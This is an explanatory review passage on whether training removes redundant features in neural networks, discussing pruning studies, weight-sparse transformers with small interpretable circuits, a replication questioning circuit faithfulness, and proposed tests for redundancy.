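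The results therefore contradict the idea that training reduces every network to a core of one fixed size. A weaker version of the idea could still be true, because Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, so the loss did not penalise large weights. Magnitude pruning may also have missed smaller subnetworks that would have worked. A larger core also doesn't necessarily contain more features. If a wide network averages many copies of a feature, most of the copies may appear necessary when the network is pruned without retraining.

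Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations for the growth of the core.

One possibility is that the starting weights determine the density. If the weights that start small are the ones that end up small and dispensable, the share of dispensable weights will be similar at every width, and training will have discarded nothing. To check this, the researchers compared the smallest 40% of the weights before and after training. The overlap was about 59% in the convolutional layers trained with Adam, but only 3–5% in the first two layers of the widest fully connected network.

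They give 16% as the overlap expected by chance. This is correct if the overlap is a share of all the weights, but then it could never exceed 40%. If it is instead a share of the smallest weights, chance would give 40%. On either reading, the overlap is above chance in the convolutional layers and below chance in the wide fully connected layers, so the starting weights may explain the result for the convolutional layers but not for the wide fully connected ones. The reading matters for the last two layers of the convolutional networks, where an overlap of 18–33% would be above chance on the first reading but below it on the second.

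Another explanation is that wider networks need more weights because they compute a different function. In that case, the additional weights would not be surplus. Schoots and colleagues compared which validation images each network classified correctly. The widest fully connected networks resembled one another and the narrowest did not, but the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by size. The comparison is crude because it ignores the networks' confidence and covers only images similar to the training data. All the fully connected networks were also more than 90% accurate, which left few images on which they could differ.

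The remaining explanation is that a wide network spreads its features over more units, with less superposition. Schoots and colleagues did not test this directly, but they cite earlier experiments in which doubling a layer from about 300 to 600 units made activations sparser and units more specific to one class under Adam and Adagrad, with mixed effects under SGD. Under this explanation too, a wide network uses its extra capacity instead of discarding redundant features.

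The training algorithm also affects how many units a network uses for the same task. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes student networks with 100 units per hidden layer that learn to imitate a teacher with three neurons. Variants of gradient descent led to solutions with more or fewer active units, as the paper's theory predicts. The teacher was the same each time, so these differences came from the algorithm and not from how many features the task required.

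### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Pruning and weight decay don't show whether a network could organise itself differently if it had to be sparse from early in training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They also made the activations sparse, forcing about three quarters of them to zero at many points in the model.

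They then looked for circuits, meaning the parts of a model that suffice for a task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that kept the loss below a target, with every other unit frozen at its average activity. They measured a circuit's size by the number of non-zero weights connecting its units.

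Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts code in general. The circuit for closing strings needed only nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single quotes from double quotes, and an attention head copied the result to the end of the string.

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the pretraining loss got worse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also describes this trade-off. When they enlarged a model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both circuit size and loss improved. The larger model is also sparser, because all of its additional weights are zeros. More sparsity can therefore go with worse or better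 predictions, depending on whether it comes from removing connections or from spreading the same number of connections across a larger model.

Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the 16-fold reduction is not evidence that sparsity makes a model better at its task.

### Are the circuits faithful?

A replication in February 2026 cast doubt on what the circuits show. It tested small models, trained on simple stories, on three tasks in English. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for two tasks, but the advantage was weaker for the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

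The replication then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten units for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". Since nobody had trained the model on this task, the search had evidently assembled a mechanism from available parts instead of uncovering one that the model normally uses.

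Some units also changed their function once the others were frozen. In one circuit, a unit appeared to classify sentences as questions, but it did not do so in the full model. In another test, the model had to give the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences in which the two had different genders. It often returned a circuit that failed when both had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases.

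Gao and colleagues partly anticipated the problem, stating that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness. Under that standard, any unit outside the circuit could take on any value it normally has without affecting the result. However, they showed that deleting a circuit from the full model severely damages the model's performance on the task. The circuits therefore contain something necessary for that performance, even if they leave out other things the model uses.

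### Less redundancy or better separation?

A sparse model's circuits could be 16 times smaller because the model has fewer copies of each feature, or because its features are less entangled. Suppose a task takes 160 connections in a dense model and 10 in a sparse one. The dense model might hold 16 copies of the same 10-connection mechanism, or a single mechanism spread over units that also serve other tasks, with many extra connections to cancel interference from those tasks.

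The search method makes the first possibility less likely. It looks for the smallest sufficient circuit, so if there were 16 copies and any one were enough, it should discard the other 15. Extra copies would add much to the measured size only if the model needed several of them together, as in the averaging example.

The replication found one way the search can hide even those copies. Many units may each push the output slightly towards the right answer. The search keeps a few and freezes the rest, which shrinks the total signal. A normalisation layer at the end of the model then scales the remaining signal back up. When the replication held the normalisation at its original scale, circuits became much larger. The full model can therefore contain a lot of repetition even when the circuit is small.

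Gao and colleagues found redundancy even inside one of their sparse models. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers write closely matching values to the same channel. Setting the later layer's contribution to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats (a unit of information) per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. Most of the later contribution was therefore predictable from the earlier one, but removing it did more harm than replacing it. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it was redundant but not unimportant, although their definition covers only units in the same layer.

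The evidence for better separation is more direct. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model propose rules such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule held had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't hold had to undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions.

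| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

These figures count only non-zero weights whose rules held across ten fresh samples of text. The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12–31%. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they share an architecture and a training set. The sparse model's rate was about six times the dense model's. The sparse models also had many more weights whose removal noticeably worsened predictions.

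One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights. The rules for these weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other cases. We would expect this if sparse training gives each connection a narrower function.

A clear rule does not show that a weight is unique, since two duplicate weights could satisfy the same rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that their method finds when a weight matters, not what it computes. Single deletions have a greater effect in a sparse model, which could mean that the model has fewer redundant connections, but it could equally mean that each of its few connections contributes more to the output.

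Gao and colleagues report that even in sparse models, concepts in the more complex circuits are still spread over several units that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. Circuits can also be compact without zero weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons in language models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's features.

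### What would show that redundancy had gone

The number of zero parameters in a trained network cannot show that training removed redundant features, because the network may never have had any. To show that it did, we would need to compare the same network at different points in training.

To show that redundant features have been discarded, duplicates would need to be present at an early checkpoint and gone at a later one. A suitable test, used by Doimo and colleagues, predicts the activity of a whole layer from a subset of its units. If redundancy is falling, the predictions should get worse as sparsity rises. This should also hold on new data, since two units can match on the training set and differ elsewhere. The test should also include units in other layers, or it would miss a repetition like the one in the bracket circuit.

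Finding that units have become harder to predict is not enough to show that a network has discarded redundant features, because noise can have the same effect. Deleting a single unit should also do more damage than before. If two copies each contribute half of an output, deleting one leaves half of it, but after the network has merged them, deleting the remaining unit removes all of it. This test is not enough on its own either, because the pair with output weights of 50.5 and −49.5 is very sensitive to deletion even though one unit duplicates the other.

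The network must also still represent the feature, because removing both copies eliminates information as well as redundancy. Researchers could test whether they can still read the feature from the remaining units, and whether the network still gets the examples that depend on it right.

Taking the same measurements on a dense copy with identical training would show whether the change was related to sparsity. Nobody seems to have run this full set of tests. The training method of Gao and colleagues would suit these tests because their models start dense and become sparse during a single run. Checkpoints from the first half of that run could show whether duplicates disappear as connections are removed, or whether the features mainly move apart.
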